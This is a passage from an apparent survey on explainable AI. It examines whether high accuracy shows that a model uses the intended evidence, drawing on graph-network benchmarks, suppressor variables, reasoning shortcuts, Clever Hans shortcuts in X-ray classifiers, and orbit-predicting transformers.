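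An explanation method can also return the motif more or less regardless of the network. In *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment*, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained one network on data where the motif was unrelated to the type of graph around it, and another on data where the two were correlated. PGExplainer, another explanation method for graph networks, gave similar explanations for both, and these closely matched the motif. Zhao and colleagues concluded that it had failed to expose the second network's bias. In *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2022) suggest also measuring whether the highlighted part preserves the prediction. If it does but doesn't match the annotation, or the reverse, the network has probably learned something other than the annotated concept. However, many graph networks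 add up values over all nodes, so even the correct motif can fail to preserve the prediction simply because it has fewer nodes.

### Evidence that does not depend on explanations

A network's design can sometimes show how it reached the right answer. In *Relating explanations with the inductive biases of Deep Graph Networks*, Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda varied the number of layers on the three benchmarks that degree can solve. All nodes in these benchmarks start with the same features, so after one layer a node's numbers depend only on its degree. A one-layer GIN or GC therefore cannot recognise a grid or a house. One-layer networks still passed the paper's threshold of 90% accuracy, so they must have used degrees. For these networks, CAM scored 1.00 against the degree annotation and 0.76 to 0.79 against the motif, so in this case there is independent reason to think that CAM was right.

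With five layers, the same two architectures scored 0.95 to 1.00 against the motif and 0.61 to 0.80 against the degree annotation. Two-layer GINs on BA2Motif fitted the degree annotation better when training had produced small weights, and the motif better when it had produced large ones. So a network's architecture, depth and high accuracy may not be enough to tell what it uses.

Another way to avoid the circularity is to use a network that people can read. In *DT+GNN*, Müller, Martinkus and colleagues (2022) trained a graph network and then replaced its components with small decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no questions. The resulting network classified every BA2Motif graph correctly. It counted the nodes it had classified as part of a house and answered "house" if there were at least five, so this network did use the motif.

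They also found a simple alternative in real data. MUTAG is a set of molecules labeled by whether they cause mutations, and several papers use nitro groups (NO₂) as the reference annotation. According to Müller and colleagues, every molecule in MUTAG contains a nitro group, so its presence cannot separate the classes. Counting degrees was 89% accurate, while a standard GIN averaged 88%. Some of the confusion arises because several papers use the name MUTAG for a different dataset, Mutagenicity.

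### When part of the annotation is enough

*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues, 2021) lists synthetic data generation as one of three areas with common pitfalls in work on graph explanations. One check on such data is whether a model needs all of the annotated evidence or only part of it. In BA2Motif, a triangle is enough to determine a graph's label, because neither the trees nor the rings contain one.

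This limits the score a faithful explanation can get. Suppose the score is the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both the explanation and the annotation divided by the number in either. The annotation is the whole house, which has six edges, three of which form its triangle. If the network uses only the triangle, an explanation with exactly those three edges scores 3/6 = 0.5, while one with the whole house scores 1 even though the network didn't use half of its edges.

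Müller and colleagues found a real case in Tree-Cycle, a benchmark that attaches rings to a balanced binary tree and asks which nodes belong to a ring. In such a tree, only the root has degree 2, but most ring nodes do. Their network classified nodes by whether they had neighbours of degree 2. It needed only two layers for this, too few for any node to have information about the whole ring. The explanation for a node therefore marked the neighbours of that node's neighbours, and Müller and colleagues argue that the remaining ring nodes should not be part of the explanation.

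A model may also identify a class without evidence specific to it, by ruling out the alternative. In BA2Motif, the readable network learned to detect only houses and classified everything else as a ring. Its explanations for houses were correct, but its explanations for rings gave high importance to only one node of the ring. The annotation marks the whole ring, and no faithful explanation could match it, because the network had not learned to detect rings.

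### The pitfalls of Faber and colleagues, and a response

These last two problems are on a list of pitfalls from Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. As Chaszczewicz (2023) summarises it in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, the list covers several ways in which a graph benchmark can be unfair to an explanation method:

- **Bias term.** The network answers one class by default, so nothing in the input accounts for that answer.
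- **Redundant evidence.** Part of the motif is enough, and a full match with the annotation would be wrong.
- **Trivial explanation.** Marking the nearest neighbours, or the nodes that a general ranking formula such as PageRank puts first, already matches the annotation without using the network.
- **Weak or badly matched network.** The network has not learned the task well, or its architecture forces it to process nodes outside the motif.

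Measuring accuracy would reveal only the weak network. The trivial explanations are also a problem in practice. Chaszczewicz cites a later comparison in which simple baselines such as PageRank almost always beat the specialised methods on the original synthetic benchmarks.

Faber and colleagues also object to tests that remove part of the graph. If a class requires motif A *or* motif B and a graph contains both, removing either one changes nothing, so both look unimportant. They recommend synthetic data with a known labelling rule and built three benchmarks meant to avoid the pitfalls. No explanation method did well on all three.

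*Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* (Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, 2022) presents a larger response, GraphXAI. Agarwal and colleagues accept the central objection that scoring a network's explanations against the annotation is incorrect if the network relies on a different rationale. Their generator, ShapeGGen, plants motifs such as house shapes throughout a large graph, labels each node by how many motifs lie in its immediate neighbourhood, and records separate annotations for nodes, edges and node features. They say that the resulting explanations are unique and free of the pitfalls.

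But the generator also builds some of the node features from the label. In the standard version, 4 of each node's 11 features are informative in this way. A network can therefore learn something about the label from the features without detecting any motif, so the evidence is again redundant. How much it can learn depends on a setting that controls how strongly the features separate the classes. A user can measure this by training a classifier on the features alone. If its accuracy comes close to the network's, the user has little reason to trust the node and edge annotations.

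When data have several valid annotations, GraphXAI compares the explanation with each and keeps the highest Jaccard index. This avoids penalising a method for finding an equally valid rationale, but it does not check whether the network used that rationale. In the earlier cat and litter box example, it would give a perfect score to an explanation that highlights the cat, even for the model that uses only the litter box. Keeping the scores separate, as Fontanesi and colleagues did, preserves more information.

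### Redundancy in networks that choose their own evidence

Some graph networks produce an explanation as part of the prediction. One component gives each edge a score between 0 and 1, and another predicts the label from the graph weighted by these scores. This design does not guarantee that the networks settle on the intended evidence, even if training also rewards short explanations. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, found that networks that differed only in their random starting point gave inconsistent explanations. They identify redundancy as the root cause, because weak pressure to keep explanations short lets them include edges that the prediction does not need. They report that redundancy is difficult to eliminate, but that combining several networks reduces the damage. A combined explanation may well match the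 annotation better, but it need not describe any one network.

In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) fed a network its own explanation as a new input and found that the scores changed mostly for edges outside the annotated motif. They think that the network has a stable signal for some edges, while the scores of others depend only on their surroundings. In one experiment, as they increased the penalty for long explanations, accuracy stayed around 95% to 97% over a wide range, then fell to about 93% and finally to 81%. Under the strongest penalties, even the scores of edges in the motif depended more on their surroundings.

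That experiment used BA2Motif and defined the "important" edges by the motif annotation. Since a network can also solve BA2Motif using average degree, the annotation alone can't establish which edges were important to the network. The proposed correction, which lowers the scores of unstable edges, improved explanation quality across several benchmarks. But insofar as quality means agreement with an annotation, this shows only that the explanations became more plausible.

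*GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that many such networks can have the lowest possible error on all data from a source while their explanations are unrelated to how they infer the labels. Even unlimited test data from that source would therefore not reveal the problem. It can arise because the component that selects the edges receives the whole graph, so it can compute the label and encode it in its choice of edges.

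### Inputs that help without being related to the label

So far, the data have contained more evidence than the model needs. In other data, the annotated evidence is not enough, and the most accurate model has to use an input that is unrelated to the label. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. Haufe and colleagues (2014) drew attention to the problem in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, and a small example shows it.

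Let the label z be +1 or −1, let n be random noise that is independent of z, and let the model have two inputs:

x₁ = z + n

x₂ = n

The rule x₁ − x₂ gives z exactly, even though x₂ is pure noise and predictions of z from x₂ alone are right half the time. x₂ helps only in combination with x₁, because subtracting it removes the noise from x₁. For example, if z = 1 and n = −3, then x₁ = −2, which on its own suggests the wrong label, but x₁ − x₂ = 1. A brain recording can have this structure if one sensor picks up a response together with background activity and another picks up only the background.

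An annotator who marks the inputs related to the label will mark x₁ and not x₂. If n follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the best rule that uses x₁ alone is right 84% of the time, and with a standard deviation of 2 it is right only 69% of the time. A model with 100% accuracy therefore cannot be using only the annotated input, so its high accuracy is evidence against the accuracy assumption.

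The rule's gradient is (1, −1), so a gradient explanation gives both inputs the same importance, apart from the sign. Measured in absolute values, only half of the total falls on the annotated input, although the explanation is faithful. Haufe and colleagues worry about the opposite error, that a researcher sees the large weight on x₂ and concludes that this sensor records the response. For linear models, they propose multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs, which describes how the inputs vary together. If n has variance s² and the two labels are equally common, this gives

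(1 + s²) × 1 + s² × (−1) = 1 for x₁

s² × 1 + s² × (−1) = 0 for x₂

The result marks only x₁, as the annotator did. It shows which inputs carry a signal related to the label, not which inputs the model uses.

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2022), Wilming and colleagues tested many explanation methods on data with suppressors. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), they derived formulas for a problem with two inputs and showed that most of the methods they studied give the suppressor some importance when the noise in the inputs is correlated. They count this as a flaw, and it is one for someone who wants to know which features are related to the label in the world. But a test of faithfulness should count it in a method's favour, because the model would lose accuracy without the suppressor. Anyone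 who builds a benchmark with suppressors therefore has to state whether it tests if explanations identify the features related to the label or the features the model uses.

### Right labels from wrong concepts

Some models first translate the input into concepts and then apply a fixed rule to them. A driving system might detect red lights and pedestrians, then apply the rule that either one means "stop". Training often supplies only the final label, in the hope that the model will learn the intended concepts because the rule depends on them. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato et al., 2023) calls it a reasoning shortcut when a model gets the labels right with concepts that do not have the intended meaning. The driving system could mistake pedestrians for red lights and still stop every time. If someone later adds a rule that lets ambulances pass red lights in an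 emergency, an ambulance using the system might not stop for pedestrians.

Exclusive or (XOR) is a compact example. The label is 1 when exactly one of two concepts, a and b, is 1. A model that gets both concepts backwards always gives the right label:

| True a, b | Correct label | Learned a, b | Label from the learned concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
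| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The table already contains all four combinations, so more data of the same kind would not help. A heatmap would not necessarily show the error either. If a and b come from two handwritten digits, the inverted model's heatmap may match a perfect outline of them, because the model uses the right digits and errs only in the values it assigns to them.

Marconato and colleagues give a condition for when this can happen. Write g for the true concept values, β for the rule that turns concepts into a label, and α for the function from true concepts to the ones the model has learned. Assume that the input determines the true concepts and that the concepts determine the label. The model is then perfectly accurate if and only if

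β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g that occurs in the data.

The intended solution is the identity, α(g) = g. The data and the rule exclude shortcuts of this kind if no other function the model can represent satisfies the condition. Marconato and colleagues also consider models that mix several such functions at random. Under the same assumptions, and for models that combine concept probabilities by logic, every perfect solution is a mixture of functions that satisfy the condition. If the identity is the only such function, it is therefore the only perfect solution.

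For XOR, we can simply count. Each of the four combinations can go to either of the two that have the same label, which gives 2⁴ = 16 functions, of which 15 are shortcuts. The usual remedies reduce this number:

- If the model has to read each concept separately, so that its value for a depends only on the true a and likewise for b, just 2 functions remain, the identity and the double inversion.
- If the same concepts must also predict a second label, a AND b, the double inversion fails, because it turns (1, 1) into (0, 0). Together with separate reading, this leaves only the identity.
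- If training also supplies the true value of a, then b follows from a and the XOR label, and only the identity remains even without separate reading.

Missing combinations make the problem worse. If the data contain only (0, 0) and (1, 1), then with separate reading 4 functions satisfy the condition instead of 2. One of them returns (0, 0) for every input.

Counting shortcuts by hand is impractical for larger rules, so *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) provides software that counts them for a given task before training. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) extends the analysis to models that learn the rule as well as the concepts. Such models require stronger conditions, because a wrong rule can compensate for wrong concepts.

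### An audit before training

The following checks need only the data, the annotations and some small auxiliary models. Each auxiliary model should be scored on held-out examples.

1. **Check the annotation against the labels.** Write the intended rationale as an explicit rule and apply it to every example. This would have caught the nitro groups in MUTAG, which are present in both classes.
2. **Measure how far the annotated evidence goes alone.** Train a strong model on the annotated parts only. If the full model later does clearly better, it is probably using something else, such as a suppressor or a shortcut.
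3. **Predict the label from what is left.** Replace the annotated part with neutral material and train on the rest. Simply cutting it out can give the label away through the size or shape of the gap.
4. **Try crude summaries of the whole input.** Use counts, sizes, averages, lengths and positions. Hiding the annotated part is not enough here. In BA2grid, removing the grid leaves a tree in both classes, and the degree rule, which depends on the grid's own edges, would go unnoticed.
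5. **Shrink the annotation.** Remove one part at a time and see whether the rest still predicts the label. If a triangle does as well as a house, an explanation should not lose points for leaving out the other edges.
6. **Look at each class separately.** If the model can recognise one class as the absence of the other, score explanations only for the class that has evidence of its own.
7. **Test unannotated inputs in combination.** Checking each input's correlation with the label will miss every suppressor. Add the unannotated inputs to the annotated ones instead and see whether accuracy rises.
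8. **Count the possible concept assignments.** If the model works through concepts, find every α that satisfies the condition above, by hand or with software.
9. **Score explanations that ignore the model.** Use the centre of the image, the nodes with the highest degree or a PageRank ranking. If one of them matches the annotation well, a high score from a real method means little.

If a dataset allows even one other way to get every answer right, a model's accuracy on it doesn't show that the model reasons as intended. The tester can then change the data, add a second annotation, or use interventions to find out what the trained model relies on. AttributionLab, another synthetic benchmark, avoids the uncertainties of training by setting a network's weights by hand.

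A search that finds no alternative is weaker evidence, since it covers only the alternatives that someone thought of. Even an imperfect alternative limits what accuracy can show. Suppose a crude rule is right for 80% of the inputs and the model for 98%. Then for at least 18% of all inputs, the model is right and the crude rule is wrong, so the model must be using something more than the rule there. On the remaining inputs, it may be following the crude rule.

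## Testing which evidence a trained model uses

An audit of the data can show that more than one kind of evidence leads to the right answer, but not which kind a particular network uses. To find that out, a tester has to change something and see whether the prediction changes. This test, called an intervention, relies only on the model's outputs, so it doesn't depend on the explanation method under evaluation. A heatmap can still suggest what to change, as long as the conclusion is based on whether the prediction changes.

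### Changing one feature at a time

The simplest intervention compares two inputs that differ in a single feature. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) did this with two image classifiers in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. One classifier was a neural network and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique. Both recognised horses in the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs with state-of-the-art accuracy for the time. But about a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag, a line of text in the corner, which nobody had noticed among the collection's 9,963 images.

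For some horse photographs, the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps were hottest on the tag, so Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out. The classifier's score for "horse" fell significantly, while the neural network's hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

Cutting out the tag shows that the classifier was using it in those photographs, and pasting it in shows that it could outweigh the rest of a picture of a car. Neither result shows that the tag was the classifier's only evidence, and it needed other evidence for the four fifths of horse photographs that had no tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered its heatmaps, they found four strategies. Two relied on tags, one on the horse and rider, and one on hurdles and other surroundings. A model can therefore use different evidence for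 different inputs, and a test on a handful of pictures may miss most of that evidence.

We learn even less from a null result, because it covers only the feature that the tester changed. The neural network passed the test with the tag, but clustering its heatmaps pointed to another shortcut. Software had added strips to the edges of the photographs to make them square, and in aeroplane photographs the strips were mostly plain blue. The network was using them to recognise aeroplanes, and changing how the software filled the strips strongly affected its output.

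Pasting a patch into an image may disturb a model regardless of what the patch shows. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) controlled for this in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, using networks they had trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Such X-rays usually carry a marker that shows which side is left or right, and the marker's style differed between the positive and negative images. They swapped the markers between one positive and one negative image, then repeated the swap with 1,000 random patches of the same size. Swapping the markers lowered the network's score for the positive image by 5.63 and raised its score for the negative image by 13.85. Judging by the reported p-values, none of the random patches lowered the first score as much, and only four raised the second score more.

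These scores are log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability of COVID-19. DeGrave and colleagues report that the positive image's score fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which lowered its probability only from 99.995% to 98.8%, so anyone who recorded only the predicted class would have reported no effect. The negative image's probability rose from about one in a million to almost exactly 50%. When a model is very confident, a tester should therefore look at the log odds before concluding that a feature doesn't matter.

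The random patches show that the marker mattered more than almost any other part of those two images, but not how often it matters in other images.

### When removing either of two features changes nothing

When evidence is redundant, a test can miss a feature that the model uses. In the earlier example of photographs with a cat (A) and a litter box (B), a fourth model, "use A or B", returns 1 if at least one of them is present. It also classifies the original data perfectly. The table shows which changes to a photograph alter each model's answer.

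| Model | Remove the cat, leave the box | Remove the box, leave the cat | Add a cat to an empty scene | Add a box to an empty scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| use A | changes | no change | changes | no change |
| use B | no change | changes | no change | changes |
| use A and B | changes | changes | no change | no change |
| use A or B | no change | no change | changes | changes |

If the model's rule is "use A or B", removing either feature alone changes nothing, because the other is enough. A tester who tried only these two removals would conclude that the model uses neither the cat nor the litter box, and the removal formula would give both an importance of 0. Adding each feature alone to an empty scene reveals that the model uses both. If the rule is "use A and B", removing either feature changes the output, but adding only one to an empty scene does not. A careful tester tries both removal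 and addition, and also removes the two features together.

SHAP avoids the zeros by averaging over combinations of features, but it gives each feature 0.5 for both "use A and B" and "use A or B", so its scores don't distinguish these models.

Carton and colleagues found two personal attacks in the abusive Wikipedia comment, but only one was marked. The comment is probably a real case of "use A or B". Longer texts and larger images can contain many more sufficient features, and each one doubles the number of combinations, so ten features have 1,024 and twenty have over a million. Testers can usually try only a few combinations, so a null result means that the model doesn't need the removed features when everything else is left in place.

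### Altered inputs that look unnatural

When a tester removes part of an image, something has to fill the space. A grey rectangle in place of a cat's head is unlike anything in the training photographs, so training did little to determine how the model should respond to it. If the score for "cat" falls, the model may have lost evidence it was using, or it may just be reacting to a strange picture. The fill can also be evidence itself. The network that recognised aeroplanes by plain blue strips might well become more likely to answer "aeroplane" if a tester covered a horse with blue.

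Each way around this problem has a drawback. A tester can fill the space with material from another real input, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers, but the join may still be visible, which is why they needed the random patches.

A program that generates images can make smoother changes. DeGrave and colleagues also trained generative adversarial networks to turn negative X-rays into positive ones and vice versa. In these networks, a generator learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. The team's classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the new class. But the generator had changed several things at once, including the lungs, the markers and the brightness of the borders, so the new predictions don't show which changes mattered.

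Researchers can retrain a model on altered inputs, as Carton and colleagues did with the marked words, so that those inputs resemble its training data. But retraining produces a different model, which may not use the same evidence as the original.

With text, testers can often write a second input that is as natural as the first. *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align* (Prasad, Nie and colleagues, 2020) mentions a model that answered "no" when asked whether a rose was red, and "red" when asked what colour it was. The picture was unaltered and both questions are ordinary, but the two answers can't both come from a correct reading of the rose's colour. This kind of test finds contradictions but doesn't identify the words or pixels that caused them.

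### Test sets in which the shortcut fails

A tester can also leave the inputs unchanged and collect examples in which the shortcut and the intended evidence point to different labels. For the cat task, half of the examples might show cats without litter boxes and half litter boxes without cats. "Use A" would then score 100% and "use B" 0%. "Use A and B" and "use A or B" would both score 50%, but "use A and B" would miss every cat, while "use A or B" would label every litter box as a cat. The tester should therefore report accuracy on each half separately.

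HANS, a test set that Prasad and colleagues used, does this for sentence pairs. Some language models predict that one sentence implies another if the second contains only words from the first. "The dog chased the cat" doesn't imply "the cat chased the dog", so a model that relies on shared words gets this pair wrong. A model whose errors match this shortcut gave it more weight than the intended evidence. If a model does well, this shortcut didn't override the intended evidence, but it may still have contributed on ordinary inputs where the two agree.

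In medicine, images with such conflicts are hard to collect, so researchers often test models on images without the shortcut instead. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube called a chest drain, so an X-ray that shows a drain usually comes from a patient who has already been diagnosed. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that performance fell on two large X-ray collections when images with drains were excluded, which suggests that the models were using the drains. However, an untreated collapse may also be smaller and harder to see, so a proper comparison should match the images with and without drains for difficulty.

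A common compromise is to test the model on data from another hospital and hope that the shortcuts don't work there. DeGrave and colleagues built two datasets for this. The first resembled those in earlier papers on COVID-19 detection, with 112,120 negative images from one US hospital and 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites. A model could therefore use any difference between the sources to predict the label. The second had 96,270 negative and 1,596 positive images, all from the Valencia region of Spain.

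DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a network ranks a random positive image above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUC was above 0.99 on new images from the same dataset but 0.70 to 0.76 on the other dataset, so the networks lost about half of their advantage over guessing. Networks trained on the Spanish data had the same problem, even though those data had looked much safer.

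A fall of this size doesn't prove that the networks used shortcuts, because the task might differ between hospitals. The published images probably show more obvious disease than images of patients who merely tested positive. DeGrave and colleagues therefore counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The gap remained, and simpler models had it too. These results and the marker swap make shortcuts the best explanation.

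A small fall in performance wouldn't have ruled out shortcuts either. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, so a shortcut based on these could still work in an external test. Patients' positioning also carried over between the two datasets. The researchers conclude that genuine signs of COVID-19 account for only a minority of the networks' performance. This seems fair, since half the performance was lost and some of the rest may come from shortcuts that still worked, although they didn't directly measure how much genuine signs contributed.

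Later work suggests that careful data collection helps with some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* trained classifiers to look for single properties, such as sharpness or contrast, that separate positive from negative images. Sharpness and contrast revealed the label in COVIDx, which computer scientists assembled, but not in three collections that medical professionals curated. However, more data of the same kind may not help. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* adds that shortcut learning in radiology is not limited to COVID-19 or to particular network architectures.

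### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Sometimes the intended rationale is a computation, so a tester can't remove it by cutting out part of the input. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied such a case in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They simulated planets orbiting suns and trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the next position from the previous ones. It had 109 million parameters and trained on 10 million sequences. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Newton's laws generated the orbits, so one might expect the network to have learned them.

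Vafa and colleagues tested this by training the network further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which should be easy for a model that had learned the law of gravity. They used 1% of the true forces in our own solar system as examples, and its predictions were poor. They then trained it on the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a short formula that fitted its predictions. Under the correct law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. Across five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. When they repeated the procedure with a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found the correct law every time.

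They also developed a general version of the test for tasks with a known underlying state, such as the board in the game Othello. They retrain the network on many small datasets in which the label depends only on the state, then compute two scores:

R-IB = the share of input pairs with the same state that get the same prediction

D-IB = the share of input pairs with different states that get different predictions

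Both scores are necessary because a network that always gives the same answer gets a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of 0. In Othello, the trained networks' preferred moves were legal about 90% of the time. Yet the transformer scored 0.70 on R-IB and 0.62 on D-IB, while an identical network not trained on Othello moves scored 0.71 and 0.84. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructed boards were often wrong but still allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. The networks seem to have learned as much about the board as they needed to predict legal moves.

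This test has its own weakness, because the extra training changes the network. Good results show that the network can easily apply what it has learned to related tasks. Bad results show that it doesn't generalise by Newton's law, but they are less direct evidence of how the original network calculated the next position.

A linear probe, like the readout that Hermann and Lampinen fitted to their image networks, can show whether the network's internal activations encode the force. But as Vafa and colleagues point out, the activations may encode several such quantities, and a probe can't show which of them the network uses.

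Intervening on a network's internal states can test whether it uses a force to make its predictions. The tester runs the network on two orbits with different forces, copies the activations that seem to encode the force from the second run into the first, and lets the first run continue. If the predicted position changes as Newton's law requires, the network is probably using those activations as a force. If the prediction doesn't change, the network may not use them, or it may hold the same information elsewhere, as in the OR problem. The copied activations may also carry other information or create a combination that never occurs in normal use, so a change in the prediction needs the same controls as a patch pasted into an X-ray.

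In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) used linear probes to investigate why Vafa's network had failed. The network divided each axis into 7,000 bins and learned a separate list of numbers for each bin. At the start of training, the lists for neighbouring bins were therefore no more alike than those for distant ones. Even after training, a probe could recover a position from these numbers with an R² of only 0.86. Without accurate positions, the network could hardly calculate distances, let alone forces.

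Liu and colleagues then trained new networks that received positions as ordinary numbers, with noise added to make the networks more robust. They varied how many past positions each network could use. In Newton's mechanics, the last two positions are enough to predict the next one. With many more, a network can instead fit an ellipse to the whole path and continue it, as Kepler did before anyone knew the law of gravity.

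| Past positions available | Probe for the force (R²) | Probe for the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately, so someone choosing between the two networks by accuracy would have picked the one that seems to rely less on Newton's law, the intended rationale. A small change in design can therefore improve a network's accuracy while apparently moving it away from the intended reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that fitting an ellipse copes better with noise. They didn't change the encoded forces or ellipses to see whether the predictions changed accordingly, so the evidence about what the networks use is still indirect.

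### Which of several predictive features a network learns

When several features predict the label, which of them a network uses depends only partly on how well each one predicts it. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), by Hermann and a new group of colleagues, distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how well it predicts the label) from its availability (roughly, how easily a network can extract and use it). The researchers varied the two independently and found that a network can prefer a less predictive feature if it is more available.

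A small linear model shows how availability can matter. Let the label z be +1 or −1, and let both inputs equal the label, except that the first is s times larger. The model's output is

w₁ × s × z + w₂ × z

Training starts with both weights at 0 and changes each weight in proportion to the size of its input. So w₁ is always s times w₂, and the first input's share of the output is s² / (s² + 1). If s = 3, that share is 90%, although both inputs predict the label perfectly. If an annotator had marked the second input as the intended evidence, the model would be accurate but would get only 10% of its output from that evidence.

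In a linear model, this effect disappears if the two inputs disagree on some examples and training runs long enough, because there is then a single best pair of weights. In more complex networks, it need not disappear. The theory in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* predicts a bias towards available features for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (simple units that output 0 for negative inputs), but not for a linear one. The paper also found that standard image networks rely on features outside the object more than the statistics of realistic data justify.

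A feature's availability can change with the training data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured availability during training and found that it rose when the shortcut agreed with the label more often. However, on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually indicates the type of bird, the measure could miss a shortcut that the network learned later than another one.

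Hermann and Lampinen's earlier finding, that the feature easier to recover from an untrained network was also easier to recover after training, suggests a simple warning sign. If a probe of the untrained network recovers the shortcut more easily than the intended evidence, the tester should suspect that the trained model relies on the shortcut, and test that shortcut first.

### Are more accurate models closer to human evidence?

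The accuracy assumption would be safer if more accurate models relied more on the evidence people use. The largest comparison suggests the opposite, at least for image networks up to 2022. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) compared 84 networks with maps of the image regions that people had selected as important for recognising an object. They used gradients to make each network's heatmap and measured its rank correlation with the human map, as a percentage of the agreement between people.

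DenseNet121 matched the human maps best, at 38%. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, the match got worse as accuracy rose. ConvNext, the most accurate at 85.8%, had a match of only 22%, the same as BagNet33, which had an accuracy of 63%. Only half of the networks did better than a single average human map used for every image. This is the same centre bias found in the pointing game.

Falling agreement between heatmaps could mean that the networks changed or that gradients described them less well. Fel and colleagues therefore also ran a test without heatmaps. They asked people and networks to decide whether there was an animal in each of the same 200 photographs, with between 1% and 100% of the important pixels visible against scrambled noise. The 199 participants had 550 milliseconds to see each picture and respond. Again, more accurate networks tended to resemble people less,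 and BagNet33 was the closest match. This is the strongest evidence in the study because it relies on predictions alone, although the noise may have been less familiar to the networks than to the people.

A model can avoid the trade-off between accuracy and reliance on the evidence people use. When Fel and colleagues trained a vision transformer to match the human maps as well as the labels, the match with the maps rose from 28.7% to 72.6% and accuracy rose by 4%. The training rewarded human-like gradients, so the better heatmaps alone are weak evidence that the network relies on what people rely on. But the network also behaved more like people in the test with hidden pixels, which the training had not targeted. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) presents the same trade-off.

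For language models, Prasad and colleagues found no clear relation between accuracy and agreement with people about which words matter. They compared eight models that decide whether one sentence follows from another, and used Integrated Gradients to score how much each word mattered. They correlated these scores with the words that people's written explanations suggested were important. On the 60 examples that experts had marked, the match seemed to rise with accuracy (r = 0.42), but this came entirely from the weakest model, which ignored word order. Without it, the correlation was −0.04. Larger transformers were more accurate than smaller ones but matched people less well. However, one of the automatic measures correlated positively with accuracy (r = 0.39) over a wider set of examples.

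This study provides limited evidence about accurate models. The models were right only 36% to 58% of the time on a deliberately difficult test with three possible answers. Prasad and colleagues measured the match only on examples that the models got wrong, because people had written explanations only for such cases. The accuracy assumption concerns correct predictions, for which the match might be different.

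In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's heatmaps matched radiologists' outlines better when the model was more confident. The rank correlation across all ten types of finding was modest, at about 0.29. Arras and colleagues had seen the same pattern in their controlled scenes.

Part of this correlation may come from the way the overlap was scored. When the model missed a finding, its confidence was low and the overlap was zero, because there was no predicted region to compare with the radiologists' outline. When Saporta and colleagues considered only findings that the model had detected, and checked whether the hottest point lay inside the outline, confidence was positively related to success for four of the ten types of finding.

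The heatmaps could match the outlines poorly even for types of findings that the model detected accurately. For tubes, pacemakers and other devices, the model had an AUC of 0.97, but the heatmaps' average overlap with the outlines was only 0.16. This may be because Grad-CAM's heatmaps are coarse and such devices are often thin.

The X-ray result is consistent with the one for image networks. Saporta and colleagues compared more and less confident predictions, while Fel and colleagues compared more and less accurate networks. A network can use the expected evidence more often when it is confident, even if a more accurate network uses it less. Apart from the test with hidden pixels, all of these comparisons use attributions to measure which evidence the model uses. A poor match may therefore come from a flaw in the attribution method, which is what many testers want to evaluate.

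These correlations describe networks from 2022 or earlier and may not hold for the much larger models of 2025 and 2026. The more recent experiments with orbits, by Vafa and colleagues in 2025 and Liu and colleagues in 2026, used small, specialised transformers and compared them with a physical law instead of human judgement. Better predictions did not bring those networks closer to the intended rationale either.

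## Building data on which only the intended evidence gives high accuracy

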